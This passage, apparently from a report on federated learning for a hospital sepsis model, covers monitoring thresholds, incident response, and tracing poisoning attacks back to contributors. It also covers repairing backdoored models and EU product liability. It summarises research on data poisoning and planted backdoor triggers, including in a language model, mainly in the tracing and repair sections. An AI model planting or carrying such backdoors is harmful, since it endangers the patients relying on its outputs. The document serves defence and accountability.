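| Complaints from patients and staff | Each hospital, monthly | Two about similar cases | Its safety lead and the auditor | The hospital can stop using the model |
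| Secret tests, and gaps between hospitals | The auditor, every three months | A score 5 points below the vendor's figure, or one hospital 10 points below the average | The vendor's board and all ten hospitals | The auditor blocks the next release |

The weekly alert rate is included because a hospital can count alerts at once, without waiting for diagnoses, whereas collecting 60 cases takes months. A sudden fall could mean that the model has stopped recognising sepsis or that the ward has healthier patients, so crossing the threshold should prompt a closer look before anyone switches the model off.

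A hospital's last 60 cases cover about three months. Testing them together is more reliable but mixes three versions of the model, so the hospital needs to log the version with every score. If detection fell to 70% and stayed there for three months, the hospital would have about a 95% chance of crossing the action level. An unchanged model would cross it about once in 200 checks.

Each hospital should be able to stop using the model without the vendor's permission, because it is responsible for its patients and knows whether its staff can manage without the scores. The auditor can block a new version but can't switch off the live one, since a ward that suddenly lost its warnings might be less safe than one with slightly worse warnings. Every hospital also needs an ordinary sepsis screening procedure that staff still know how to use.

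The contract should also cover a vendor that delays. If two hospitals cross their action levels in the same month, the vendor should have to restore the last good version within a day, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. If the model had not changed and each hospital's results were independent, two hospitals would cross their levels together by chance in fewer than one month in 500.

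## Finding the cause and repairing the model after a failure

When two hospitals cross their action levels in the same month, the vendor has to act before anyone knows the cause. It also has to be careful, because some of the steps that protect patients can destroy evidence. A sensible order is:

1. Halt updates. The vendor stops combining contributions and cancels any release in progress.
2. Restore a sound checkpoint. The vendor copies the faulty version for the investigation, then switches the hospitals back to the last version that still passes its tests on current data.
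3. Preserve the logs. The vendor and the hospitals turn off automatic deletion. They keep the saved versions, the contributors' updates, the test results and the record of which version produced each score.
4. Tell the other parties. All ten hospitals need to know, including those that have seen nothing wrong, and the deadlines for reporting to the authorities may already be running.
5. Find the cause.
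6. Repair the model and put the repaired version through the full release gate.

If tests on old patient records show that the model has changed, the vendor can start by running the records of the missed patients through saved versions of the model to find when the errors began. With 60 monthly versions, this takes about six tests if the vendor tests the middle version, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. The method works for a sudden fault but not for a slow decline, which has no first bad version and suggests a feedback loop or a gradual change in the records.

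Once the vendor knows the month, it can ask each hospital what changed. Staff at Hospital 7 might remember the new blood-result codes right away. If nobody reports anything, the vendor has to look for the cause in the updates.

### Tracing one error back to a contributor

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes FLForensics, a method that starts from one wrong answer and calculates which contributors pushed the model towards it. The method works only if the coordinator saved the shared model and every contributor's individual update at intervals during training. Jia and colleagues saved them every ten rounds.

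Suppose the model answered "no sepsis" for a patient who had it. For each saved round, the coordinator calculates the loss for that wrong answer, a number that falls as the model becomes more confident in it. An update that lowers this loss makes the mistake more likely. Each contributor's score is:

s = − sum over saved rounds of (learning rate × gradient · update)

The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each weight rises. The dot means multiplying each entry in the gradient by the matching entry in the update and adding the results. For example, a model with two weights might have a gradient of (−2, 1), an update of (0.3, −0.1) and a learning rate of 1. That round adds −(−0.6 − 0.1) = 0.7 to the score. The score is positive, so this update pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

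If the coordinator used this score alone, it would blame innocent hospitals. Honest updates from a hospital whose patients rarely have sepsis will push the model towards "no sepsis" for everybody. The coordinator therefore calculates a second score, s′, for the same answer to an unrelated input, which can be random noise. An attacker's second score should be low because its updates mostly affect the inputs it chose, while the honest hospital scores high on both.

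The coordinator then groups contributors with similar pairs of scores and clears the groups whose average first score isn't positive. For each remaining group it divides s′ by s, and it flags the group if the result is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined. In this invented example, each group is a single hospital:

| Hospital | s | s′ | s′ / s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
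| Attacker | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.13 | Flagged |
| Honest, with few sepsis cases | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 | Cleared |
| Honest, with typical patients | −0.2 | −0.1 | Not needed | Cleared |

The combined ratio is (0.1 + 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57, which falls between the attacker's ratio and that of the honest hospital with few cases.

Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics with three attacks on five datasets: small photographs, clothing, handwritten digits, fruit and tweets. Each test had 100 contributors, or 40 for the fruit, and a fifth of them were attackers. In 11 of the 15 combinations of attack and dataset, the method found every attacker and flagged nobody else. In the other four, it missed at most 12.5% of the attackers and wrongly flagged at most 3.8% of the honest contributors. When it used only the first score, it usually flagged at least 10% of the honest contributors. An older method that looks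 for attackers during training did much worse. Against one of the attacks on small photographs, it missed 85% of the attackers and flagged 54% of the honest contributors.

Storage is manageable for small models. Saving 150 rounds from 100 contributors took 15 gigabytes. If the sepsis model were 100 megabytes, a year of monthly rounds, each with ten updates and one shared model, would take about 13 gigabytes. But anyone who broke into the vendor's computers could try to extract patient data from the saved updates.

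FLForensics also depends on conditions that the ten hospitals might not meet. The coordinator has to be honest and able to see individual updates, but secure aggregation hides those updates. In every test, at least 10% of the contributors were attackers, because Jia and colleagues consider attacks by fewer ineffective. However, a single attacker succeeded in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work by enlarging its update. The grouping step used groups of at least seven, so it would need changes to identify one hospital among ten.

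The most serious condition for using FLForensics is that the wrong answer must come from a targeted attack. In one test, where the attackers' trigger was so small that it had almost no effect, FLForensics flagged 10 of the 80 honest contributors and none of the 20 attackers. This can happen because the method always flags somebody if any group has a positive average first score, since at least one such group must have a ratio no higher than the combined ratio.

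A vendor that ran the method on one of the 6% of sepsis cases its model normally misses could therefore suspect an innocent party. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether a targeted attack caused the error. Their check was right for 48 of 50 errors caused by attacks and 49 of 50 other errors. They also found that the method fails against attacks that make the model worse in general. They didn't test honest mistakes such as Hospital 7's coding change.

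Online learning may leave even less evidence for tracing a failure. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that federated tracing methods typically assume someone stored the gradients during training, and that developers of code-completion models don't keep them.

### Contribution scores and unusual contributors

Another way to look for a bad contributor is to measure how much each one improves the model. Researchers developed these contribution scores mainly to divide rewards. Many of them use the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average amount a contributor adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

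Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, give an example with three contributors:

| Who takes part | Value of the model |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or A alone | 0 |
| B alone, or A and B | 1 |
| C alone, or A and C | 2 |
| B and C, or all three | 3 |

A never adds anything, so its Shapley value is 0. B always adds 1 and C always adds 2. The order doesn't matter here, but it usually does in real federated learning, because how much one hospital's data add depends on what the others have already supplied. An exact calculation for ten hospitals would require training a model for each of the 1,023 possible groups, so researchers approximate it by recombining the updates from a single training run.

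Some systems treat a low contribution score as a sign of wrongdoing. *TriCon-SF* (2025), a design for healthcare, labels any contributor whose Shapley score falls below a chosen threshold "Free-rider or Malicious" and flags it for exclusion or further inspection. It has no separate label for an honest hospital that scores low because its patients are unusual.

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, show why one is needed. They trained image classifiers with five contributors and compared an approximate Shapley score with a simpler score that measures how closely each update resembles the combined update. The five scores always add up to 1, so the average is 0.2.

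| Contributor | Similarity score | Shapley score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, with data like the others' | 0.203 | 0.191 to 0.222 |
| Attacker with false labels | 0.188 | 0.192 |
| Honest, with only 6% of the data (separate test) | 0.054 | 0.198 |

The Shapley score barely distinguished the attacker from the honest contributors. When the coordinator used an averaging rule designed to resist attacks, the attacker had the highest Shapley score, probably because the rule had already removed most of the damage. The similarity score identified the attacker, but it gave a far lower score to an honest contributor with little data. A vendor that expelled whoever had the lowest similarity score could easily lose its smallest hospital.

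Contributors can also manipulate the scores. Pejo and colleagues designed an update that lowers a chosen rival's score while limiting the damage to the model. The attacker needed access to the other contributors' updates and to only 1% to 3% of the test data. If hospitals compete, a low score is therefore weak evidence against the hospital that received it.

Secure aggregation makes scoring harder because the vendor sees only the total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues instead calculate each contributor's score from what the others report, so no contributor can inflate its own score. This makes the scores somewhat less accurate. In their example, the method gives contributor A a score of 0.75 although A adds nothing. In a test with nine contributors, one of them an attacker, the attacker came last almost as often as it did under an approximate Shapley score. But the other eight had similar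 data, and coming last does not prove that a contributor is an attacker, since one comes last even when all are honest.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) extended the overlapping groups of FedGT, described earlier, to many rounds and compared the groups' results. It measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every attacker and accuses nobody else. With 15 contributors, the best method scored between 0.97 and 1 when the contributors' photographs were similar, and between 0.72 and 0.88 when they differed. Testing over many rounds may weaken privacy, because a contributor's models become very similar from one round to the next.

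Even a reliable score for a hospital's contribution to accuracy would not capture the other ways it helps the model. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) also scored contributors on how much they improved the model's fairness between groups, its reliability when inputs are noisy and its resilience against inputs designed to fool it. With 20 contributors, the correlations between these rankings and the accuracy ranking were all between −0.08 and 0.08, so they were practically unrelated. With four contributors, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.31. A hospital that adds little to overall accuracy might still be the one that keeps the model fair to older patients.

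These scores are still useful for deciding where to look first. A sudden fall in one hospital's score is a good reason to call the hospital, but not to expel it.

### From a flag to an accusation

Even a very accurate tracer can accuse mostly innocent contributors if attackers are rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 contributors are attackers, and a tracer catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

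attackers flagged = 0.95 × 5 = 4.75

innocent contributors flagged = 0.02 × 995 = 19.9

The tracer flags about 25 contributors, of whom about 5 are guilty. The same tracer looks much better in a group with as many attackers as Jia and colleagues used:

| Contributors | Attackers | Attackers flagged | Innocent flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 190 | 16 | 92% |
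| 1,000 | 5 | 4.75 | 19.9 | 19% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% |

The last two rows show the difficulty for the hospitals. A flag is strong evidence against the flagged hospital if the vendor already has good evidence that one of the ten attacked the model. But if the real cause was a feedback loop, the tracer still has an 18% chance of flagging at least one hospital, and any flag would be wrong.

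A flag should therefore lead to limited, reversible action. The vendor can leave out the flagged hospital's next update while an auditor examines its records, and the hospital should see the evidence and have a chance to reply. Expelling all 25 contributors in the larger group would remove 20 honest ones, possibly those with the most unusual data. A lawsuit based only on the flag would be weak because the defendant has a four in five chance of being innocent. In some cases, however, courts can presume a cause.

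A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If the vendor put the 25 through another test with the same error rates, about 4.5 attackers and 0.4 innocent contributors would fail both, so 92% of the remaining suspects would be guilty. But two calculations on the same updates are likely to be wrong about the same unusual hospital. The second test should use different evidence, such as the hospital's training records or its log of who had access to them.

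Tracing is least useful when the harm arises only from a combination, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Suppose Hospital A's records contain a hidden fault, which causes 12 extra missed cases once the vendor adds clean records from either Hospital B or Hospital C. There are six orders in which the three could join. In four of them the harm appears when A joins, in one when B joins and in one when C joins:

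A's Shapley share of the harm = 12 × 4/6 = 8 cases

B's share = C's share = 12 × 1/6 = 2 cases

The calculation is correct, but B and C broke no duty, so the contract shouldn't make them pay for a calculated share of the harm.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

An investigation depends on accurate records, but the parties that keep them have reasons to alter them. *BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) proposed an early solution based on blockchains, which are shared records that participants can add to but can't easily rewrite. Each contributor publishes a hash of its update on a public blockchain and sends the update itself to a private one, which combines the contributors' updates. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code.

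If someone finds a backdoor months later, anybody can hash the stored update and compare the result with the public hash. A match shows that a hospital sent that particular update, but not that the update caused the harm. Contributors also pay deposits, which the system can take automatically if it detects cheating. This penalty looks unwise because tracing methods often flag the wrong party.

Ten hospitals that know one another could do this without a blockchain if each sent a hash of its monthly update to the vendor, the auditor and the other hospitals. This would also allow some tracing under secure aggregation. The hospitals would keep their own updates and hand them to the auditor only after a failure. The auditor would check that the updates match the hashes and add up to the total the vendor received. If the total is different, somebody has lied, but the mismatch wouldn't show who.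 The hospitals would give up some privacy, but only to the auditor and only for the months under investigation.

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) addresses the case where even taking part is confidential. The system keeps contributors anonymous unless they repeatedly break one of two rules. Each registered contributor receives a credential that proves membership of the group without identifying the member. Two organisations share the coordinator's job. The contributor splits its update into two parts, neither of which reveals anything on its own, and sends one to each organisation. Together, the organisations can check that the update is within an agreed size without either of them seeing it.

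Each submission carries a pseudonym that lasts for one round. If a contributor sends two different updates in the same round, their pseudonyms match, but nobody can use the pseudonyms to track the contributor across rounds.

VeilFL removes a contributor's anonymity in two stages. After a confirmed fault, a committee uncovers a tag shared by all of that contributor's faults, so the group can count them without knowing who the contributor is. Once the count reaches an agreed number, a separate committee can help identify the contributor. Mishra and colleagues chose this gradual approach because an oversized update can be an accident. The added cryptography takes about two milliseconds when preparing a submission and three when checking it, not counting the size check itself or the training.

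VeilFL can establish only two faults, a duplicate submission and an oversized update. Anyone can verify a duplicate from the public log. Nobody outside the two organisations that run the private check can repeat it, so the evidence for an oversized update is that both signed the rejection. Contributors have to trust these organisations to follow the rules and not to collude.

VeilFL can't establish that an update within the size limit was harmful, a task Mishra and colleagues explicitly exclude. It would accept a carefully made backdoor, as well as Hospital 7's coding change. Since the system never opens accepted submissions, an investigator could not use it to learn who sent a harmful one, even after a patient had died. This is a serious drawback for the ten hospitals, which already know who takes part.

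### Repairing the model

The vendor can't repair the current model just by subtracting a bad update. If Hospital 7's records introduced a fault in March, every hospital's April training started from weights that already contained it. For this reason, *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) describes contributors' updates as intertwined. The vendor can return to an earlier version, retrain without the bad contribution, or try to remove its effects from the current model, which researchers call approximate unlearning.

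| Repair | Cost | Main weakness | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Very little computation | Loses everything learned since the old version | Run the old version on current data |
| Retraining | High, and the other hospitals have to take part again | Keeps any bad data that nobody found | Test on the missed patients and compare with the fixed baseline |
| Approximate unlearning | Often much lower | May leave the fault in place | Compare with a retrained model, or see whether a planted trigger still works |

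Rollback is the best emergency repair, but the restored version has to predate the fault. If the vendor discovers the March fault in September, it would have to restore February's version, because August's already contains the fault. Doing so would also discard six months of useful training from the other nine hospitals.

To recover that training, the vendor can start from February's version and repeat the later rounds without Hospital 7's faulty records. This takes much less work than retraining from scratch, but the other hospitals need to have kept their data for each month.

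How well retraining works also depends on how well investigators traced the cause. In one test, FLForensics missed 2 of 20 attackers. When Jia and colleagues retrained the model without the contributors it had flagged, the attack success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6% and accuracy rose slightly. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) warns that a retrained model is not a perfect standard when some manipulated data may remain, and that existing unlearning methods get worse quickly when investigators have identified less than 80% of the bad data. Even 90% may be too little, because if an attacker supplied 1,000 poisoned examples, 100 would remain, which is more than Souly and colleagues needed for their fine-tuning backdoor.

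Approximate unlearning can be much faster than retraining. In one test on small photographs in *FedCARE* (2026), retraining took about 143 minutes and the new method took five, with nearly the same accuracy on the remaining data. FedCARE also reduced a backdoor's success rate to zero, while two of the methods it was compared with left the rate above 25%. The method in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs only a short series of the attackers' stored updates. It uses them to calculate changes that cancel the attack, then trains the model briefly on good data. On three standard datasets, this brought the attack's success rate close to zero and restored the model about as well as retraining, in far fewer rounds.

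These results are encouraging, but *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the word "unlearning", cites tests in which existing methods often failed to remove behavior that poisoned data had caused. The tests covered several kinds of attack and model, so a method that worked on a standard set of photographs may not work on a vendor's own model.

One way to test a repair is to plant a known fault and see whether the repair removes it. *HermesHFL* (2026) did this with a language model that sorts bank customers' questions. One contributor's 200 training examples all carried a trigger and a false label, and after two rounds the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. Retraining and four unlearning methods then reduced this rate to less than 1%. Some backdoors fade without any repair, so a control run is important for comparison. When the coordinator ignored the request to remove the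 data in the control run, the rate rose to 100%.

The sepsis vendor could run the same test on a separate copy of its model. Success would show that the method can remove that kind of fault, but the real attacker's trigger may be different and unknown. The vendor should therefore also test the repaired model on the patients the faulty version missed, and on similar patients whose data was not used in the repair.

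Hospitals may not want to take the vendor's word that a repair worked. *PrivEraserVerify* lets contributors jointly confirm the removal by checking for fingerprints, without planting backdoors. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) notes that markers for such checks need careful design and increase communication between the parties.

If the cause was an honest mistake, correcting the contribution may be better than deleting it. Hospital 7's recoded blood results describe real patients, and a model trained without them may do worse on that hospital's wards. The vendor can convert the results to the old codes and repeat the training. If the cause was a feedback loop, there is no bad contribution to remove, so the vendor has to retrain the model on records that include the staff's response to each warning.

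## Who pays for the harm

Repairing a model does not compensate patients whom the faulty version has already injured. In the European Union, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) will soon give these patients a stronger claim to compensation. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day under neither set of rules, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

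Under these rules, the patient has to prove that the model was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They don't have to show that the vendor was careless.

### What the new rules cover

Under the Directive, software is now a product, whether a hospital installs it or uses it through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Under the old rules, it was disputed whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Free products also count if a company supplies them commercially. The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

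Only people can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient dies or suffers organ damage after a missed sepsis warning | Yes |
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes |
| A coding assistant destroys someone's private photos | Yes, though there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists |
| A coding assistant destroys a company's database | No, because the claimant is a company and the data are professional |
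| A recruitment tool wrongly rejects an older applicant | No, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss is enough |
| A hospital pays for needless tests after false alarms | No, because the claimant is an organisation and the loss is purely financial |

People whose losses the Directive excludes can still sue under other rules, such as contract, negligence or discrimination law. But they can't use the Directive's no-fault rule or its help with evidence.

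### When a model that learns is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn" after release. According to the Directive's introduction, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable when that behavior causes harm. The manufacturer of Matthias's elevator would therefore probably have to pay if the elevator injured someone, but not if it only made someone miss a meeting.

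Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm or the sepsis model, failed to do so. Missing one patient probably wouldn't prove a defect, since nobody expects the model to catch every case. The patient has a much better argument if the vendor declared that the model catches 94% of cases and the faulty version catches 85%. The vendor can't avoid liability by listing every possible failure in the instructions, because a warning doesn't make a defective product safe.

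A version isn't defective merely because a better one came before or after it. The patient therefore needs more than proof that February's version would have given a warning. A breach of the limits in the vendor's change plan would be stronger evidence. A recall is also relevant evidence, but it doesn't create a presumption that the product was defective, so a vendor has little reason to delay a rollback for fear of admitting fault.

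Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they released the product. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises a change, or if it can supply updates. The sepsis vendor controls every monthly version it issues, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the model was safe when the hospitals bought it. But if a hospital fails to install a safety update, the vendor may not be liable for harm that the update would have prevented.

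If Hospital 3 retrains its copy without the vendor's permission, changes it substantially and then uses it on patients, the hospital is liable as a manufacturer. The vendor doesn't give permission just by making retraining technically possible. The hospital can avoid this liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it didn't change, but this would be difficult if retraining had altered all the weights.

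Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time, whatever the vendor itself knew. The vendor could hardly use this defence for a feedback loop, given the published simulations. It might have had a better argument about faults that appear only when clean data are added, at least until Clarke and colleagues published their experiments. Even before that, a test of the combined model might have revealed the defect without explaining it.

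### What the patient has to prove

Suppose a fault lowers the share of sepsis cases caught from 94% to 85%. Out of every 100 sepsis patients, the model now misses 15 instead of 6. If the faulty version misses the same six patients as before and nine others, the chance that the fault explains any one miss is:

(15 − 6) / 15 = 60%

This may not be enough, because national courts often require a high degree of probability. Running the patient's record through both versions of the model would give a much clearer answer, but the vendor holds both versions.

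Under the Directive, once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the vendor to present technical evidence in an understandable form. If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the model did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The European Union's example of an unmet safety requirement is a product without the logging that the law requires.

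If the model was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once the patient shows that it is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The Directive gives no percentage for "likely", but 60% might well be enough.

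The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. It could show that the previous version would have missed the patient too, or that earlier treatment would not have helped.

The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A vendor that used secure aggregation can't hand over Hospital 7's update, and the Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The patient's claim against the vendor, however, depends on whether the released version was defective, not on which hospital caused the defect.

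### When somebody else contributed to the harm

A third party's role in causing damage doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. For the patient, this rule settles most cases of model poisoning. If a malicious employee at Hospital 7 plants a backdoor and the vendor releases a defective version, the vendor owes the patient full compensation, even if Hospital 3's doctors overlooked obvious symptoms.

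The model still has to be defective, so the vendor could argue that no reasonable level of safety would have stopped such a skilled attack. That argument seems weak when a model fails to warn about sepsis whenever a trigger appears, because people are entitled to expect a warning. Only fault by the injured person, or by someone for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation, and a sepsis patient will rarely have had any influence over the model.

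When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the patient can demand the full amount from any of them without waiting for them to agree on their shares. The one that pays can then recover part of the money from the others, a right called recourse.

### Is a contributor's update a component?

The manufacturer of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. If Hospital 7's contribution is a component, the patient can sue Hospital 7 directly without proving negligence. Otherwise, Hospital 7 is only a third party.

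The Directive defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is integrated into a product or connected to it, including raw materials. This could include a change to a model's weights. But the European Union also says that information is not a product. The answer may depend on what the hospital sends:

| Contribution | Argument that it is a component | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
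| Patient records | They are the raw material of training | They are information, and the finished model need not contain them |
| A federated update | It is an intangible item that the vendor builds into the model | Averaging merges it with nine others, so it has no separate function |
| A LoRA adapter | It is software that runs as part of the model | The vendor may have merged it with other adapters |

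The case is strongest for an adapter that stays separate and weakest for patient records. Under the definitions, Hospital 7's liability for the same coding error could depend on the form of its contribution, which would be odd.

Even if the update is a component, Hospital 7 has defences. A component manufacturer isn't liable if the defect comes from the design of the whole product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. Hospital 7 could say that it followed the vendor's training procedure exactly, and that the vendor designed a system that couldn't handle a change of codes. It might also argue that it never placed a component on the market, since it only sent updates to a research partner. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), it will probably take some time for court decisions to clarify the new rules.

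### Models released before the deadline

Suppose the vendor supplies its model to the ten hospitals in October 2026 and issues a faulty version in March 2027. The 1985 rules still apply to products released before 9 December 2026. But the European Union treats a substantially modified product as a new one, released on the date of the modification, even if the change results from an AI system's continuous learning. The March version would therefore come under the new rules if it is a substantial modification.

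A smaller update is harder to classify. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law, and under the AI Act a change that the provider planned and assessed in advance isn't substantial. A vendor with a thorough change plan might therefore keep an old model under the old rules for years. The patient could argue that the March update is itself software, released after the deadline. The Directive gives this argument some support, because its definition of control includes updates among the components a manufacturer can supply. A careful vendor would assume that the new rules apply.

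The same distinction affects how long patients can claim. They have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. They must also sue within ten years of the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten- or 25-year period, but a smaller update doesn't.

The ten-year limit could be harsh for people injured by a model that keeps learning. Suppose a vendor releases a model in January 2027 and only ever makes small updates. A faulty update in December 2036 injures a patient in February 2037. The ten years ended in January, before the injury, even though the fault is only two months old. The patient would have to argue that the update was a substantial modification or a separate product, or sue under other law.

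### Models that a consortium runs

So far, the vendor has been the obvious manufacturer. Now suppose the ten hospitals run the model themselves through a committee that votes on each release. The Directive counts anyone who develops a product as a manufacturer, even if they develop it for their own use. A patient could argue that all ten hospitals are manufacturers and claim full compensation from whichever has the most money. Public funding wouldn't exempt a hospital, because the rules also cover products made for publicly funded services.

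A hospital that voted for a release probably had control over it, even if it had only one vote and couldn't release anything alone, because authorising or consenting to a change is enough for control. The position of a hospital that voted against the release is less clear, as it may still have helped develop the model. Hospitals couldn't avoid responsibility by hiring a contractor to run the server, since a party that has a product designed or made for it is also a manufacturer if it presents itself as one, and possibly even if it doesn't.

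The hospitals could set up a company to issue the model, which would make the manufacturer easier to identify. But if the company has little money, a patient might win a lawsuit and still not be paid. Countries may create compensation schemes for such patients but don't have to. The company should therefore have enough insurance before it first releases the model.

### A claim for €1,000,000

In the version of the example with a vendor, Hospital 7 changes its blood-result codes without telling anyone, and the next version of the model gives no warning for a patient at Hospital 3. The patient survives with permanent injuries and a loss of €1,000,000. The contract terms below are invented.

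The patient sues the vendor. The vendor's test results show that the version fell well below its declared accuracy, and the previous version gives a warning when the vendor runs the patient's record through it. The court finds the model defective, and the vendor pays the full €1,000,000. Hospital 7's mistake makes no difference at this stage.

The vendor then seeks recourse against Hospital 7. If Hospital 7's update is a component, the Directive confirms that the vendor can pursue the hospital, but leaves the details to national law. If not, the vendor has to rely on its contract or prove negligence. Suppose the contract assigns half of the loss to the hospital for not reporting the change and half to the vendor for not detecting it, and caps the hospital's liability at €300,000.

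| Situation | Hospital 7 pays the vendor | Vendor's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| The contract applies, with the cap | €300,000 | €700,000 |
| The contract applies, but has no cap | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| The contract says nothing, and the vendor can't establish any other claim | €0 | €1,000,000 |
| The vendor can't prove that Hospital 7's data caused the fault | €0 | €1,000,000 |

The last row describes a serious risk, because a flag from a tracing method is weak evidence by itself. Records of when Hospital 7 changed its codes would be stronger evidence. The patient receives the same compensation in all four rows.

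If the update is a component, the patient could instead claim the whole €1,000,000 from Hospital 7, and the €300,000 cap would be no defence. Hospital 7 would then have to recover €700,000 from the vendor. If the vendor were bankrupt, the hospital would bear the full loss despite its cap. Hospitals should therefore ask for proof of the vendor's insurance before they send their first update.

The patient might also sue Hospital 3, for example because its doctors ignored visible symptoms. A hospital that only uses the model isn't its manufacturer, so this claim would depend on national rules about medical negligence. The patient can't collect compensation twice for the same loss.

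### What contracts and insurance can change

No contract can limit what a liable manufacturer owes an injured person, and national law can't set a financial ceiling either. A contract can only decide which party ultimately bears the cost. The Directive expressly recognises one such agreement, in which a manufacturer waives its right to recover compensation from a small software company whose component it uses. A startup that supplies an adapter might negotiate this protection, but a large hospital couldn't rely on the provision.

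Contracts between AI vendors and hospitals are rarely public. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to review terms on indemnities, recourse, software updates and access to information, without suggesting any wording. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. For the ten hospitals, the main terms could be:

| Term | Possible wording | Why it helps |
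|---|---|---|
| Warranty on data | The hospital has reported every change in coding, equipment or definitions since its last update | A hospital can keep this promise, whereas it can't promise that its records contain no errors |
| Hospital's indemnity | A hospital that breaks the warranty covers the resulting loss in proportion to its fault | Hospitals that did their job don't pay for Hospital 7's mistake |
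| Cap | €300,000 for each faulty version, except for deliberate harm | A small hospital can afford to take part |
| Vendor's indemnity | The vendor repays anything that a hospital owes patients above its cap | The cap still works if the patient sues the hospital first |
| Evidence | Each party keeps its updates, versions and logs for as long as patients can claim | The parties can prove who broke a promise |
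| Insurance | The vendor insures each faulty version for at least €10 million | The indemnity is worth little if the vendor can't pay |

The warranty should not make a hospital promise that its data are harmless, because clean data can activate another hospital's hidden fault, and the innocent hospital could then have to pay. The contract should also state the vendor's duties, including the duty to tell hospitals which changes matter. Otherwise the vendor could collect from Hospital 7 for failing to report a change that the hospital had no reason to think important.

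Insurance has to account for the fact that one version can injure many people. If it harms one patient at each hospital and each loses €1,000,000:

total claims = 10 × €1,000,000 = €10,000,000

A policy might pay at most €5 million for all claims with a single cause. If those claims came to €10 million, the vendor would have to pay the other €5 million itself, even though the policy would easily have covered any one patient's claim. The hospitals' own policies may not cover the shortfall, because insurers often exclude liability that a customer accepted only by contract. Reed Smith recommends checking product liability, cyber and professional technology policies against the new rules, including what they exclude and how they treat indemnities. A hospital should ask its insurer about an indemnity before signing it.

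### National laws

EU countries have to turn the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. When Reed Smith reviewed progress in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress. According to Januschewsky, Germany's parliament then passed a new law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry had consulted on a draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

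A delay in passing the national law that implements the Directive can hurt patients, because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as possible, but they can't always make up for the missing law.

The countries must adopt mostly the same rules, but some differences will remain. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was impossible to discover, while Germany keeps this defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for difficult cases, and Reed Smith notes that the courts may have to decide whether that wording is allowed. Compensation for pain and suffering also depends on national law, so patients with the same injury from the same faulty version could receive different amounts.

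### The dispute over new AI liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault. It might have helped some people whose losses the product rules exclude. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

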